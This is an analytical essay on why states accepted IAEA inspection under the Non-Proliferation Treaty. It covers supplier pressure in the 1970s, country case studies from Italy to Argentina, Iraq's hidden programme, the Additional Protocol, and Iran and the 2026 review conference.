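Nuclear power grew quickly in the 1970s, mostly in rich countries. At the end of 1978 the world had about 110,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity, some 6 per cent of its total generating capacity. Forecasters expected twelve developing countries to have power reactors by 1984. Most other developing countries benefited, if at all, from radiation in medicine, isotopes used to find water, and new crop varieties that already covered millions of hectares. The IAEA was an important channel for such help, but its statute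 entitled all its members to assistance, so a country did not have to join the treaty and accept Article III to receive it.

García Robles thought the greatest improvement the Latin Americans had won was in Article V, which promised non-nuclear states a share in peaceful nuclear explosions through an international body. The IAEA drew up guidelines and in 1974 created an office to handle such explosions. According to Timerbaev, no country ever officially asked for one, because of the radioactive contamination and the lack of a convincing use. The United States had already ended its own programme in 1973.

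### The supplier limits of the 1970s

Article IV left open whether the right to nuclear energy included making the materials for a bomb. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008) reports that American officials warned before the treaty opened for signature that a country could legally reach "nuclear pregnancy" and then withdraw. India's 1974 nuclear test made the danger hard to ignore, although India had not joined the treaty.

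The main nuclear exporters met in London from 1975 to 1977 to agree on common rules. In April 1977 President Jimmy Carter indefinitely deferred commercial reprocessing in the United States, hoping that other countries would do the same. The US Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of March 1978 restricted exports of technology for enrichment, reprocessing and heavy water (which allows a reactor to run on natural uranium), and required every country with an American nuclear agreement to renegotiate it. The US government decided not to export such plants at all for the time being.

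Shaker thought this ran counter to the letter and spirit of Article IV. His country, Egypt, had signed the treaty but not yet ratified it. The first review conference, in 1975, had noted with satisfaction that nobody had identified anything in the treaty as interfering with the inalienable right. But at the General Assembly's special session on disarmament in 1978, many developing countries complained about restrictions on nuclear exports. The session declared in its final document that measures against proliferation must not jeopardise the right.

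According to Timerbaev, some developing countries argued that the duty to exchange technology as fully as possible had no non-proliferation limit, because paragraph 2 does not mention Articles I and II. The suppliers replied that this contradicted the purpose of the treaty. Their argument about paragraph 2 was stronger, since "fullest possible" leaves the seller to judge what is possible, and Castañeda had admitted from the start that the obligation was imperfect. The recipients had a stronger case on fairness. They had accepted permanent inspection to prove that their plants were peaceful, and the exporters were now refusing to sell them certain plants even under inspection.

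In 1967, West Germany, Italy and Japan demanded that nobody restrict their fuel cycles. Ten years later, they were among the sixteen members of the London group and were helping to decide which parts of the fuel cycle other countries could buy.

No party left the treaty over these limits. If governments had accepted inspectors mainly in exchange for technology, at least a few would probably have reconsidered when the exporters withheld it. This evidence is imperfect, because a country that left and ended its comprehensive inspections would also have lost its American supplies under the 1978 law. But most of the complaining countries were buying little from the United States.

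## Which reasons best explain why states accepted?

Access to technology explains only part of why governments accepted Article III. Herzog (2025), in *Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Treaties*, sorts the scholarly explanations into five groups: national security, international pressure, global norms, benefits that depend on the treaty, and domestic politics. He thinks researchers need to do more work before they can choose between them. None of the groups is specifically about the burden of being inspected. Euratom's members and Japan argued about that burden for years, so any comparison of reasons for accepting Article III has to include it.

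Accepting inspection also involved separate decisions to sign the treaty, to ratify it and to conclude the agreement with the IAEA that let inspectors in. Italy took these steps between 1969 and 1977 and may have had a different reason for each.

| Explanation | Who should join | When | On what conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology access | Countries that need foreign reactors or fuel | When they want to buy | Promises of supply |
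| Security | Countries with a nuclear ally, or whose rivals also join | After the ally gives assurances or the rival commits itself | Guarantees, and inspection of neighbours |
| Pressure from suppliers and allies | Countries that depend on a government that wants them in | Soon after that government begins to insist | Few |
| Softened inspection | Countries with little nuclear industry first, industrial countries later | Once the inspection rules are settled | Limits on what inspectors may do |
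| Reputation and détente | Countries whose intentions others suspect | When relations with rivals improve | Equal status |

West Germany signed when Willy Brandt's government wanted better relations with Eastern Europe, and ratified after Euratom had won its inspection terms. Japan ratified partly to protect its supply of American fuel, after it obtained the same terms as Euratom.

### Rewards, threats and the odds of being caught

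Verdier's *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* (2008) treats the treaty as a contract in which the nuclear powers reward other states for not building bombs. In his basic model, two rivals each decide whether to arm. A state gains *z* if it alone has the bomb and loses *z* if only its rival has it, so *z* measures how intense the rivalry is. Building the bomb costs *c*, so arming improves a state's position by *z* − *c*, whether or not the rival arms.

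If *a* is the reward for joining the treaty and *d* the penalty for staying out, a state joins when

*a* + *d* ≥ *z* − *c*

Suppose a state's rivalry makes a bomb worth 5 to it, and the bomb costs 3. The nuclear powers must find rewards and penalties worth at least 2 to get the state to join. If the bomb is worth only 2, it costs more than it brings, and the state will join without them. If the bomb is worth 10, the nuclear powers need rewards and penalties worth at least 7, and may prefer to leave the state out.

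A state could also join and cheat. Call the chance that it escapes detection *q* and the punishment for a cheat who is caught *s*. On Verdier's assumptions, a caught cheat also loses the reward, so honesty pays when

(1 − *q*) × (*a* + *s*) ≥ *z* − *c*

If rivalry makes a bomb worth 5 to a state, the bomb costs 3, the reward for complying is 1 and the punishment for cheating is 4, inspectors have to catch at least 40 per cent of cheats to deter cheating. Without any chance of detection, no reward or punishment would be large enough, so the nuclear powers had good reason to insist on inspection.

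Verdier divides the states into three groups. Sweden, Mexico and Senegal, among others, joined on the treaty's terms alone. Allies of the superpowers also needed guarantees, favours or threats. A third group, including India and for decades Brazil and Argentina, stayed out. He tested the argument on membership data and reports a statistical relation between the burden of compliance on a country, the incentives it received from the superpowers and its decision to join.

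His model better explains why a state renounced the bomb than why it admitted inspectors, because it has no term for the burden of inspection on the inspected state. He says that, with few exceptions, the superpowers' European allies were ready to sign and ratify the treaty when it was offered. But five NATO members delayed ratification until 1975 over the terms of inspection.

Statistical studies also struggle to identify motives. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* points out that membership data cannot distinguish a country that joined because it never planned a bomb from one that gave up its plans because of the treaty. Governments hide weapons programmes, and few countries have completed one, so small changes in the data can greatly affect the results. Diplomatic records show more directly what worried governments when they decided.

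### India's test and the change in supplier policy

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device in the Rajasthan desert and called it peaceful. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied. O'Mahoney uses American diplomatic records and earlier historical work to ask why Italy, Japan and South Korea all ratified the treaty within about two years of the test. For each country he asks whether the test changed opinion there, whether it changed what the United States or Canada did, and whether their actions affected the decision to ratify. The main alternative explanation is that all three would have ratified when they did without the test.

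Before India's nuclear test, US policy was to leave the holdouts alone. In January 1969 President Nixon told his National Security Council that there was to be "no arm twisting" over the treaty, and a written order followed in February. Five days after the test, Henry Kissinger commissioned a review that asked whether Washington should press others to join. In August he still doubted that pressure could make any difference. Fred Iklé, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, replied that Japan and Italy were close to a decision. Officials thus chose the countries where pressure seemed most likely to work, so we cannot infer from the results how well it would have worked elsewhere.

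The explosion at first made ratification less likely. Italians and Japanese who wanted to keep a nuclear option now argued that the treaty was failing. Japan's prime minister, Kakuei Tanaka, said in June that ratification was under serious reconsideration. American offers of reactors to Egypt and Israel, neither of which had ratified, also weakened the argument that a country needed the treaty to get fuel.

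Canada went further than the United States and made some sales depend on ratification. South Korea wanted a CANDU power reactor and a research reactor from Canada. On 19 December 1974 the Canadian cabinet made ratification a precondition of the power reactor sale, and on 6 January 1975 Canada's foreign minister wrote to his South Korean counterpart to tell him so. Later that month South Korea's delegation at the IAEA suddenly began to ask about the treaty's safeguards. The American representative to the IAEA remarked that earlier mentions of the treaty had met "little more than blank stare".

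O'Mahoney argues that South Korea decided to ratify before the US Senate resolution of 7 March 1975, which proposed to delay a loan for another reactor. Many scholars had credited Washington with the decision because the country ratified soon after the resolution, on 23 April. But on 26 February a Canadian diplomat in Seoul said he had been told in confidence that President Park Chung Hee had decided to ratify. Park's formal approval came on the same day as the resolution, so the argument depends on the diplomat's report. The South Korean ministers who recommended ratification in January had also linked it explicitly to buying the reactors.

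South Korea is the clearest example of a government accepting Article III in order to get technology. But Canada made this a condition of supply more than six years after the treaty opened for signature, and Article IV did not require it to do so. Park also continued his secret nuclear weapons programme until December 1976, so he evidently did not regard ratification, or the inspections that would follow, as a decision to give up the bomb.

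### Italy: inspectors without the treaty

The Italian Chamber of Deputies endorsed the treaty overwhelmingly in July 1968, and the State Department's intelligence bureau expected ratification to be a "mere formality". But the bureau also reported, in a document described by the National Security Archive, that some influential Italians saw a permanent promise not to have nuclear weapons as permanent "second class" status. Italy had also joined the other Euratom members in refusing to ratify until they had an agreement with the IAEA.

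That agreement was ready in April 1973, and the softened inspection terms had removed the stated obstacle, but Italy still did not ratify. After India's test, Roberto Gaja, the most senior official in the foreign ministry, and Achille Albonetti, a nuclear expert, published articles that helped start a dispute in the Italian press. A collection of essays included a call for an Italian bomb. As late as February 1975, Roberto Ducci, the ministry's political director, argued that Italy would face fewer safeguards outside the treaty, which was true under the rules that suppliers applied at the time.

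American officials tried to make staying out of the treaty look risky. Iklé told Ducci that countries outside it might increasingly be at a disadvantage. After the oil embargo of October 1973, Italy's state electricity company, Enel, wanted American help to finance four nuclear power stations. Iklé warned an Italian diplomat that Congress might obstruct credits and nuclear cooperation if Italy did not ratify. In March 1975 the Canadian prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, visited Rome, where the Italians asked for uranium. The Canadians promised only that they would consider the request seriously once Italy had ratified both the treaty and the safeguards agreement.

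Italy treated joining the treaty and accepting inspection as separate issues. Under Article 25(b) of the Euratom agreement, safeguards remain in force for states while they are parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so Italian officials asked for a waiver that would let the safeguards apply to Italy even if it did not ratify. They were prepared to admit the IAEA's inspectors if that would satisfy Italy's fuel suppliers, but they were trying to avoid the promise not to acquire nuclear weapons.

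The United States and Italy's European partners refused. They told Italy that the agreement would not take effect until every state concerned, including Italy, had joined the treaty. Italy's delay was therefore holding up its partners. The lower houses of parliament in two of them, West Germany and the Netherlands, had approved the treaty before India's test. The Italian Senate approved the treaty on 23 April 1975, and all five Euratom members ratified on 2 May.

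Prime Minister Aldo Moro told Italy's ambassador in Tokyo that Western uranium suppliers "have unmistakably conditioned their deliveries to our ratification". Because he was explaining the decision to one of his own diplomats, he had less reason to exaggerate than in a public speech. Gaja and Ducci never changed their minds, but according to the American ambassador in Rome, the pressure had made their political superiors aware of the consequences of further delay.

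Supplier pressure explains Italy's ratification better than Japan's, because Japan was still negotiating the details of inspection when the pressure began. In both cases, the oil crisis makes it hard to separate supplier pressure from the desire for technology, since expensive oil made reactors more valuable just as suppliers became stricter. But the governments were mainly afraid of losing a supply they already had or had been counting on. They ratified when suppliers threatened to restrict their access, which Article IV had promised to improve.

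No supplier had to carry out its threat against any of the three. O'Mahoney suggests that this may explain why Matthew Fuhrmann, in a 2009 statistical study, found that treaty members were no more likely than others to obtain nuclear cooperation agreements, and perhaps less likely. The countries most afraid of a cutoff joined and kept their supplies, so the threat's effect does not appear in the data.

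### Australia: a change of government

Australia had a defence pact with the United States and New Zealand, but in April 1968 its prime minister, John Gorton, told Dean Rusk that he could not rely on American nuclear weapons if someone attacked or blackmailed his country. He objected to giving up the nuclear option for 25 years, the treaty's initial term, without knowing what would happen in the region. Rusk wrote that Gorton sounded "almost like DeGaulle", who had built a French bomb because he doubted American guarantees.

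The United States sent experts to Canberra to discuss uranium enrichment, peaceful nuclear explosions and how the IAEA would inspect. Australians also feared that the treaty would freeze their nuclear industry in a "primitive state". The experts found that staff of the Australian Atomic Energy Commission were confident they could make a weapon on very short notice and wanted to be able to do so. Those officials would not even have considered signing if the United States had not interpreted the treaty as allowing an ally to station its own nuclear weapons in Australia.

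Gorton's government signed the treaty in February 1970, days before it took effect. Like Japan, Australia could then put off ratification. If the burden of inspection had been the main obstacle, Australia could have ratified soon after the IAEA approved the model agreement in April 1971. It waited until the Labor Party, which was less worried about threats in the region, won the December 1972 election. The new government ratified on 23 January 1973, sixteen months before India's test, while Nixon's order against pressing other countries was still in force.

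Security best explains why Australia delayed, and domestic politics, which is not among the five explanations compared here, explains when the delay ended. The alliance was the same before and after the election, but the government's trust in it and its view of how dangerous Asia was had changed.

### Sweden: a neighbour's bomb

Neutral Sweden had no ally's nuclear guarantee and had the skills to build its own weapon. According to Verdier, Prime Minister Tage Erlander told the United States in 1963 that Sweden could do so "rather quickly and quite easily". He said it did not want to, but the decision would depend on whether West Germany acquired nuclear weapons. He hoped the great powers would agree to end nuclear tests and prevent new nuclear states, which would spare his government the choice.

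A treaty that bound West Germany would matter more to Erlander than help with reactors. Sweden signed in August 1968 and ratified on 9 January 1970, six weeks after West Germany signed. The timing fits his reasoning but does not prove that West Germany's signature led Sweden to ratify. Sweden ratified five years before West Germany did, so it accepted the treaty without full assurance that inspectors would work in West German plants.

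Sweden also ratified more than a year before the IAEA had approved the rules on inspection. It had a serious nuclear industry, so it does not fit the theory that industrial countries joined only after softening the rules. Its government was active in disarmament diplomacy and held a seat on the Geneva committee, and a long delay would have been embarrassing. Neutrality alone did not lead states to join early. Switzerland, also neutral, signed the day before West Germany and did not ratify until 1977.

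### The countries that stayed out

India, Brazil and Argentina were offered the same peaceful technology under Article IV as other states, and after 1971 they could have had the same limits on inspection. If either had been enough to persuade states to accept inspection, all three would probably have joined.

India also risked losing aid if it did not sign. In late 1967 the Canadian high commissioner, James George, warned the prime minister, Indira Gandhi, that Canada's parliament would probably respond to a refusal by demanding a review of its economic aid and nuclear cooperation. She had already considered this, but with China on India's border and Pakistan "lurking on the sidelines", she saw no alternative to keeping the option of making nuclear weapons. Even Vikram Sarabhai, the head of India's Atomic Energy Commission, who opposed developing a nuclear explosive, wanted a freeze on the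 superpowers' nuclear forces and stronger guarantees against nuclear threats. He also argued that either every country or none should be allowed peaceful nuclear explosions.

The treaty could not give India what Erlander hoped it would give Sweden, because it recognised China as a nuclear-weapon state and did not require China to disarm by any date. Pakistan would not sign unless India did. Rusk similarly expected Brazil's delay to lead Argentina and Chile to delay.

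Brazil's objections were about technology and status rather than a nuclear-armed neighbour. Its foreign minister wanted Brazil to be able to make its own nuclear explosives for civil engineering, which the treaty forbids. Its ambassador said the treaty would place his country under a "technological freeze" for 25 years, and American intelligence reported a widespread feeling that the treaty was an affront to Brazilian sovereignty. Article IV was meant to attract countries that wanted technology, but Brazil's wish for technology was one of its reasons to refuse.

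Argentina is the best test of supplier pressure because, like South Korea, it was buying a Canadian reactor in May 1974. South Korea ratified the treaty within a year. Argentina did not join until 1995, and its Canadian reactor still began operating in the 1980s. A threat to withhold supplies works best on a buyer with no alternative supplier, and Argentina could more easily look elsewhere because a West German company had just built the country's first nuclear power station. South Korea also depended on the United States for its defence and for reactor finance.

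Some governments also saw value in keeping others uncertain. In June 1968 Yitzhak Rabin, Israel's ambassador in Washington, said it would be a mistake to make clear to Arab states that they faced no Israeli nuclear threat. Because inspection reassures neighbours, a government that wants them to worry has a reason to refuse it.

### How much did alliance pressure matter?

Recent scholars have given the United States more of the credit. In *Slow but Successful US Promotion of the NPT*, a chapter of *The Hegemon's Tool Kit*, Gibbons (2022) finds that American diplomacy was decisive in bringing Japan, Indonesia, Egypt and Cuba into the treaty. She argues that Washington could more easily persuade states that were more closely tied to the American-led order. *Beyond Nonproliferation Hegemony* (Shaw 2022) describes the methods used, which ranged from routine messages to requests by national leaders,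 offers of nuclear assistance and threats to withhold other aid. Cuba, an enemy of the United States, joined in 2002 after an American official accused it, without proof, of having a biological weapons programme.

*The Hegemon's Tool Kit* weighs this account against security, fairness and domestic economics. One reviewer objects that it defines security too narrowly, as the willingness to join if neighbours or adversaries do. Japan also received stronger American defence assurances, which could count as either security or alliance pressure. The reviewer adds that the book underplays the Soviet Union's large part in the early ratifications. Moscow also pressed American allies to sign. In October 1968 a senior Japanese official complained of "heavy pressure" from the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, and his ambassador.

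Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2015 that the two superpowers needed most states to comply voluntarily under a grand bargain, because coercing every state would have been too great a burden, and that they jointly coerced the rest. They found support in the negotiating record and in a data set of how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply. The historian Leopoldo Nuti objects that they neglect the wider Cold War, especially Soviet concern about West Germany (reported in Maddux and Macdonald 2017, *Article Review Forum 68*).

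The years from 1969 to 1974 fit neither theory well. Nixon had ordered his officials not to press other governments, and he privately encouraged Japan to delay. When the Japanese prime minister, Eisaku Satō, asked him in January 1972 whether Japan should ratify, Nixon said that Japan might take its time and "keep any potential enemy concerned". Satō then told him that only a fairly technical question about inspections was holding up ratification, but Nixon repeated his point. Nixon was thus less eager for the treaty than the government he was supposedly pressing.

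American pressure does not explain acceptance by Australia and South Korea well either. Prime Minister Gorton resisted a personal appeal from Secretary of State Rusk, and his successors ratified when Washington was not pushing. In January 1975 an American diplomat confirmed that the United States had not made ratification a condition of any of its dealings with South Korea. Canada, which had no nuclear weapons of its own and led no bloc, had done so.

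American assurances helped some allies sign. West German officials feared that the treaty might outlast NATO and leave them without either American protection or the right to build a bomb. President Johnson responded by reaffirming American security commitments in his speech on 1 July 1968, when the treaty opened for signature. The speech helped remove an objection to signing, but it gave West Germany no reason to admit inspectors.

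### Signing, ratifying and admitting inspectors

Signing had few drawbacks and could improve a country's reputation. South Korea signed on the first day, and within two years President Park Chung-hee was taking steps towards a bomb. Most reluctant states signed because of security assurances, relations with rivals or a wish to avoid blame, and they could still bargain after signing.

Supplier pressure mattered most at ratification, when a government had to give up the option of building nuclear weapons for at least 25 years. It worked on countries that depended on imported fuel or reactors and had few other sellers. It came too late to explain the ratifications by Sweden and Australia, and it did not persuade India. Euratom's members and Japan would not ratify before 1973 because they wanted softened inspection terms first, though in Italy's case getting those terms was not enough.

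Countries with large civil nuclear industries found inspection hardest to accept, and they could agree to it mainly because the model agreement limited it. Other countries already had inspectors or had little to inspect. Even India, which never joined the treaty, admitted IAEA inspectors to the power station it had built with American help. Many governments found it harder to renounce the bomb than to accept the inspection that the treaty also required.

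The table gives the step that each explanation helps to account for in each country, or the evidence against it.

| Country | Technology access | Security | Pressure | Softened inspection | Reputation and détente |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | Weak; it was developing its own | Signing, after American assurances | Weak; the United States did not target it | Ratifying and inspection | Signing, under Brandt |
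| Japan | Ratifying, to keep American fuel | Mainly a reason for delay | Ratifying, after 1974 | Ratifying and inspection | Some part in ratifying |
| Italy | Ratifying, for fuel and credits | Unclear | Ratifying; the strongest reason | Needed, but not enough | Resentment of "second class" status caused delay |
| South Korea | Ratifying, for Canadian reactors | A reason to seek the bomb | Ratifying, from Canada | No sign of it | Unclear |
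| Australia | Weak; it feared restrictions | Explains the delay | Failed in 1968 | Not enough; it waited until Labor won | Unclear |
| Sweden | Unclear | Signing and ratifying; fear of a German bomb | No sign of it | No; it ratified before the rules existed | Plausible |
| India | Offered, but it refused | Explains refusal, because of China | Failed, from Canada | Not enough | Weaker than its security fears |
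| Brazil | A reason to refuse | Unclear | Weak | Not enough until the 1990s | Sovereignty mattered more |
| Argentina | Bought reactors without joining | Expected to wait for Brazil | Failed; it had other suppliers | Not enough until the 1990s | Unclear |

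## Did states accept more intrusive inspection after 1991?

The limits on inspection that West Germany and Japan won in the 1970s lasted about twenty years. In 1991 the world learned that Iraq, which had ratified the treaty in 1969, had been working on a nuclear weapon while it received IAEA inspectors. The agency then asked for some of the access that industrial countries had spent years keeping out of the model agreement. Those countries' response helps show why they had originally accepted inspection.

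### What Iraq hid

Inspectors visited Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad, about twice a year to check the fuel of its research reactors. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were trying to enrich uranium in other buildings there and at sites the IAEA did not know about.

Iraq's largest enrichment project used calutrons, machines that send a beam of uranium ions through a magnetic field. The field bends the path of the lighter uranium-235 slightly more, so collectors can catch it separately. The United States had used calutrons to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb but later abandoned them as inefficient, and few people expected anyone to build them again. Iraq installed them in a plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, and also worked on gas centrifuges.

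After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, UN Security Council Resolution 687 gave inspectors access to almost any place in the country. In June 1991 they photographed trucks carrying calutron parts away from a military base while Iraqi guards fired into the air. Iraq admitted in July that it had a uranium enrichment programme, and the IAEA's board ruled that Iraq had broken its safeguards agreement.

Material accountancy did not detect the programme because Iraq had never declared the uranium. Iraq extracted some of it from its own phosphate ore, concealed some of its imports, and purified uranium near Mosul for its calutrons. The model agreement exempted ore, but Iraq should have declared the uranium once it was pure enough to enrich. Because Iraq left this uranium out of its reported stocks, receipts and shipments, none of it could show up as material unaccounted for, however accurately inspectors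 measured the rest.

Accountancy worked better for the material it covered, though partly through luck. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq secretly planned to extract highly enriched uranium from its declared reactor fuel, enough for one bomb, before the IAEA could react. Inspectors found all the fuel in place in November, and bombing stopped the work in January 1991. The IAEA learned of the plan only in 1995, after the defection of Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes.

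### What the Additional Protocol added

The IAEA first tried to make fuller use of its existing powers. In 1992 its board asked states to submit the design of a new plant as soon as they decided to build it, and reaffirmed the agency's right to request special inspections. The agency soon used that right in North Korea, which had told it that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on one occasion, in 1990. One isotope of plutonium decays into americium at a known rate, so the proportion of americium shows when the plutonium was last purified. The IAEA's samples suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium several times. In February 1993 the agency asked to inspect two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty.

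Other improvements needed the consent of the inspected states. The board approved a model text for them, the Additional Protocol, in May 1997.

| | Model agreement of 1971 | Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| What the state declares | Nuclear material and the plants that handle it | Also uranium mines, fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material, workshops that make centrifuge parts, exports of specialised equipment, every building on a nuclear site and ten-year plans |
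| Where inspectors may go | Strategic points, on routine visits | Any place on a nuclear site, other declared places, and undeclared places to take environmental samples |
| Notice | 24 hours or a week for most visits | 24 hours, or two hours for another building on a site they are already inspecting |
| Choice of inspectors | The state has 30 days to accept or refuse | The state has three months to object, after which its consent is automatic |

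Environmental sampling means wiping surfaces with a cloth and analysing the dust. A uranium oxide particle one micrometre across contains about 13 billion uranium atoms, of which about 90 million are uranium-235 if the uranium is natural and nearly 8 billion if it is enriched to 60 per cent. A mass spectrometer can easily tell these apart, so a few specks can show that someone has enriched uranium in a room, even after the machines have been removed. The method also suited manufacturers, because inspectors learn about the material from a sample but very little about how the machine works.

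The protocol protects commercial secrets through managed access. A state may cover equipment, switch off screens or restrict inspectors' routes to hide commercially sensitive information or information that would help someone build a bomb. But the IAEA must still be able to establish that the place contains no undeclared nuclear material or activities. In 1971 the negotiators had kept inspectors away from secret processes by confining them to strategic points, but under the protocol inspectors may enter the rooms where those processes take place.

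The protocol limits inspectors' access. They may not check declarations "mechanistically or systematically", and they must give their reasons for a visit in writing. If a state cannot open an undeclared place, it must try to satisfy the IAEA some other way, such as by letting inspectors take samples at an adjacent site.

### Why Japan and Germany agreed

On 30 June 2025, 144 states had additional protocols in force, and 138 of them also had comprehensive safeguards agreements (IAEA 2025). The other six were the five nuclear-weapon states and India. In June 2026, Japan's mission to the international organizations in Vienna told the IAEA's board that 140 states had both kinds of agreement, after Guinea and Somalia had joined.

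Japan had objected to inspection for most of a decade before it ratified the treaty. It signed the Additional Protocol in December 1998 and brought it into force a year later, the first country with nuclear power stations to do so, according to Ichimasa (2006), in *Japan and the International Efforts on Non-Proliferation*. Since 2004 Japan has organised a group of states that promotes the protocol to others. Japan's mission in Vienna made a statement for the group in June 2025, with 50 co-sponsors.

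Ichimasa, a researcher at an institute close to the Foreign Ministry, stresses Japan's commitment to disarmament, but the government also had more practical reasons. It was building a large reprocessing plant at Rokkasho and accumulating plutonium, so it needed other countries to believe that its intentions were peaceful. It also wanted a stronger inspection system to apply to North Korea, and in January 2004 Japanese officials were urging Iran to ratify a protocol. Japan would have been badly placed to recommend inspection to other countries if it had resisted inspection itself.

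Germany and Euratom's other non-nuclear members signed a joint protocol on 22 September 1998. It took effect on 30 April 2004, the date the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024) gives for Austria. Germany's position had changed a lot since 1967. Engineers who had worked for the German company MAN had sold centrifuge designs to Iraq, and other German firms had supplied equipment, so it was hard for Bonn to argue that inspection was the main threat to its technology. Germany had also given up much of the industry it once wanted to protect, abandoning its commercial reprocessing plant in 1989 and its fast breeder reactor in 1991, before either had operated.

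Both countries had also grown used to inspectors. Since 1977 the IAEA had been visiting their plants without causing the damage their industries had predicted. The old complaint about inequality returned during the protocol negotiations, and the nuclear-weapon states again answered it with voluntary measures, concluding protocols of their own. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* (2021) notes that these differ from the model. The American protocol allows the government to exclude activities for national security reasons.

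### Why Brazil and others refused

Brazil argues that the Additional Protocol is voluntary and opposes making it the standard for IAEA safeguards, according to Hiroshima for Peace, a website run by Hiroshima prefecture. In its 2008 defence strategy, Brazil said it would accept no further restrictions under the treaty until the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament. Brazilian officials also point out that Brazil and Argentina have inspected each other through a joint agency since the early 1990s, alongside the IAEA.

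Commercial secrecy is another Brazilian concern. In 2004 Brazil put panels around the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant, and the IAEA had to negotiate how much of the equipment its inspectors could see. But managed access was meant for this problem, and Brazil got a version of it without the protocol. The protocol would also give inspectors access to the workshops that make centrifuge parts and to related research, some of it belonging to the navy, which wants a nuclear-powered submarine.

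Other governments give different reasons. Egypt will not accept more inspection while Israel stays outside the treaty. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, insists that voluntary measures "shall not be turned into legal safeguards obligations". South Africa, one of its members, has had an Additional Protocol since 2002 and wants every state to adopt one, but agrees that doing so is voluntary.

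Most of the 140 states with additional protocols in force have few or no nuclear plants, so the total makes acceptance look easier than it was. The harder cases are non-nuclear states that have built enrichment plants. Of these, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands have protocols in force, but Argentina, Brazil and Iran do not.

### What states received in return

The protocol contains no new promise of nuclear technology. The main benefit the IAEA offered was fewer routine inspections. Once the agency has concluded that a country has no undeclared nuclear activities, it can adopt "integrated safeguards". It may then check the used fuel at an ordinary power reactor about once a year instead of every three months. This reduction was valuable to Japan, which had more than fifty reactors. At the end of 2022 the IAEA had concluded that 74 of the 134 states with both agreements had no undeclared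 nuclear activities, and it was applying integrated safeguards in 69, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024(2) IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2024).

Some suppliers later made the protocol a condition of trade. Since 2005, Australia has required it of non-nuclear states that buy its uranium. In 2011 the main exporters made it a general condition for transfers of enrichment and reprocessing technology, though they accepted the arrangement between Brazil and Argentina as an alternative. But more than a hundred states already had protocols in force by 2011, and in 1998 Japan and Germany already had the technology that the protocol would have helped them obtain.

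India, which has never joined the treaty, gained the largest new opening in nuclear trade. In 2008 the exporters exempted it from the rule that buyers must accept inspection of all their nuclear material. India agreed to a protocol, but it deals mainly with India's exports. In 2006, while the United States and India were arranging the exemption, Ichimasa warned that it might lead to the collapse of the treaty's whole system.

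This record counts against the claim that states accept inspection in exchange for access to technology, at least for countries that already had a nuclear industry. Japan and Germany may have been protecting access they already had, but no supplier had threatened to cut them off over the protocol, as suppliers had threatened Italy in 1975. More likely, they wanted to be trusted, and they could agree because managed access kept the burden of inspection low.

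One government did accept the protocol as part of an explicit exchange. Iran mainly wanted relief from sanctions, and under the 2015 nuclear deal it agreed to apply the protocol provisionally in return for other countries lifting them. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions, and Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2021.

### Iran since the attacks of 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. The same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June. Israel attacked Iran that day, and the United States bombed Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan on 22 June. The IAEA still does not know exactly where the new plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026).

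The agency withdrew its inspectors by the end of June, and Iran suspended cooperation. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on how to resume it. By late October inspectors were working in Iran again, but not at the three bombed plants (Massoud, 2025). Iran ended the Cairo agreement on 20 November (IAEA, 2026). A second war with Israel and the United States began on 28 February 2026, and nuclear sites were attacked again.

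In September 2026 inspectors visited the Bushehr power station, and the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. In its report of 13 November, the agency said it could not conclude that no declared material had been diverted, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. Director General Rafael Grossi asked Iran for "incremental steps". Iranian Deputy Foreign Minister Kazem Gharibabadi said that inspectors would not see the damaged plants until the war had ended permanently and Iran's conditions had been met, according to the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026).

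The main worry is uranium enriched to 60 per cent. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of it on 13 June 2025, enough for about ten bombs by the agency's standard if Iran enriched it further. Unlike in the Iraqi case, the IAEA knew about the material and had measured it, but it can no longer measure how much remains. That gap is not evidence of diversion, and Grossi has reported no sign that Iran is trying to rebuild the damaged plants.

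Iran accuses the IAEA of having helped the attackers, which Grossi rejects. A government considering more inspection can now see that having inspectors in a plant does not protect it from bombing. It can also see that Iran made suspicions harder to answer by limiting for years what inspectors could check. Inspections continued elsewhere. Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access* reports that Grossi told the Security Council inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field at over 1,400 facilities in 2025.

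### The review conference of 2026

The treaty's members met in New York for four weeks and finished on 22 May without an agreed document, for the third conference in a row. The president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, never put his final draft to a decision. The most immediate cause of the failure was the dispute over Iran. A paragraph in square brackets, which marked it as not agreed, ended with the words "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The American delegation insisted on naming Iran. Iran refused and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its inspected plants, according to diplomats quoted in the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026).

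Soldier of the Pen's blog post *International Safeguards at the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026) reproduces the successive drafts, which show how little the members could agree to say about Article III. The first draft described a comprehensive agreement together with a protocol as "the enhanced verification standard" for a state that has both. Viet dropped the phrase, and the last version calls the protocol a "voluntary, sovereign decision" and encourages states to conclude one. Brazil could have accepted that wording. At the IAEA's board in June, the European Union, which includes Germany, still called the two agreements together the current standard.

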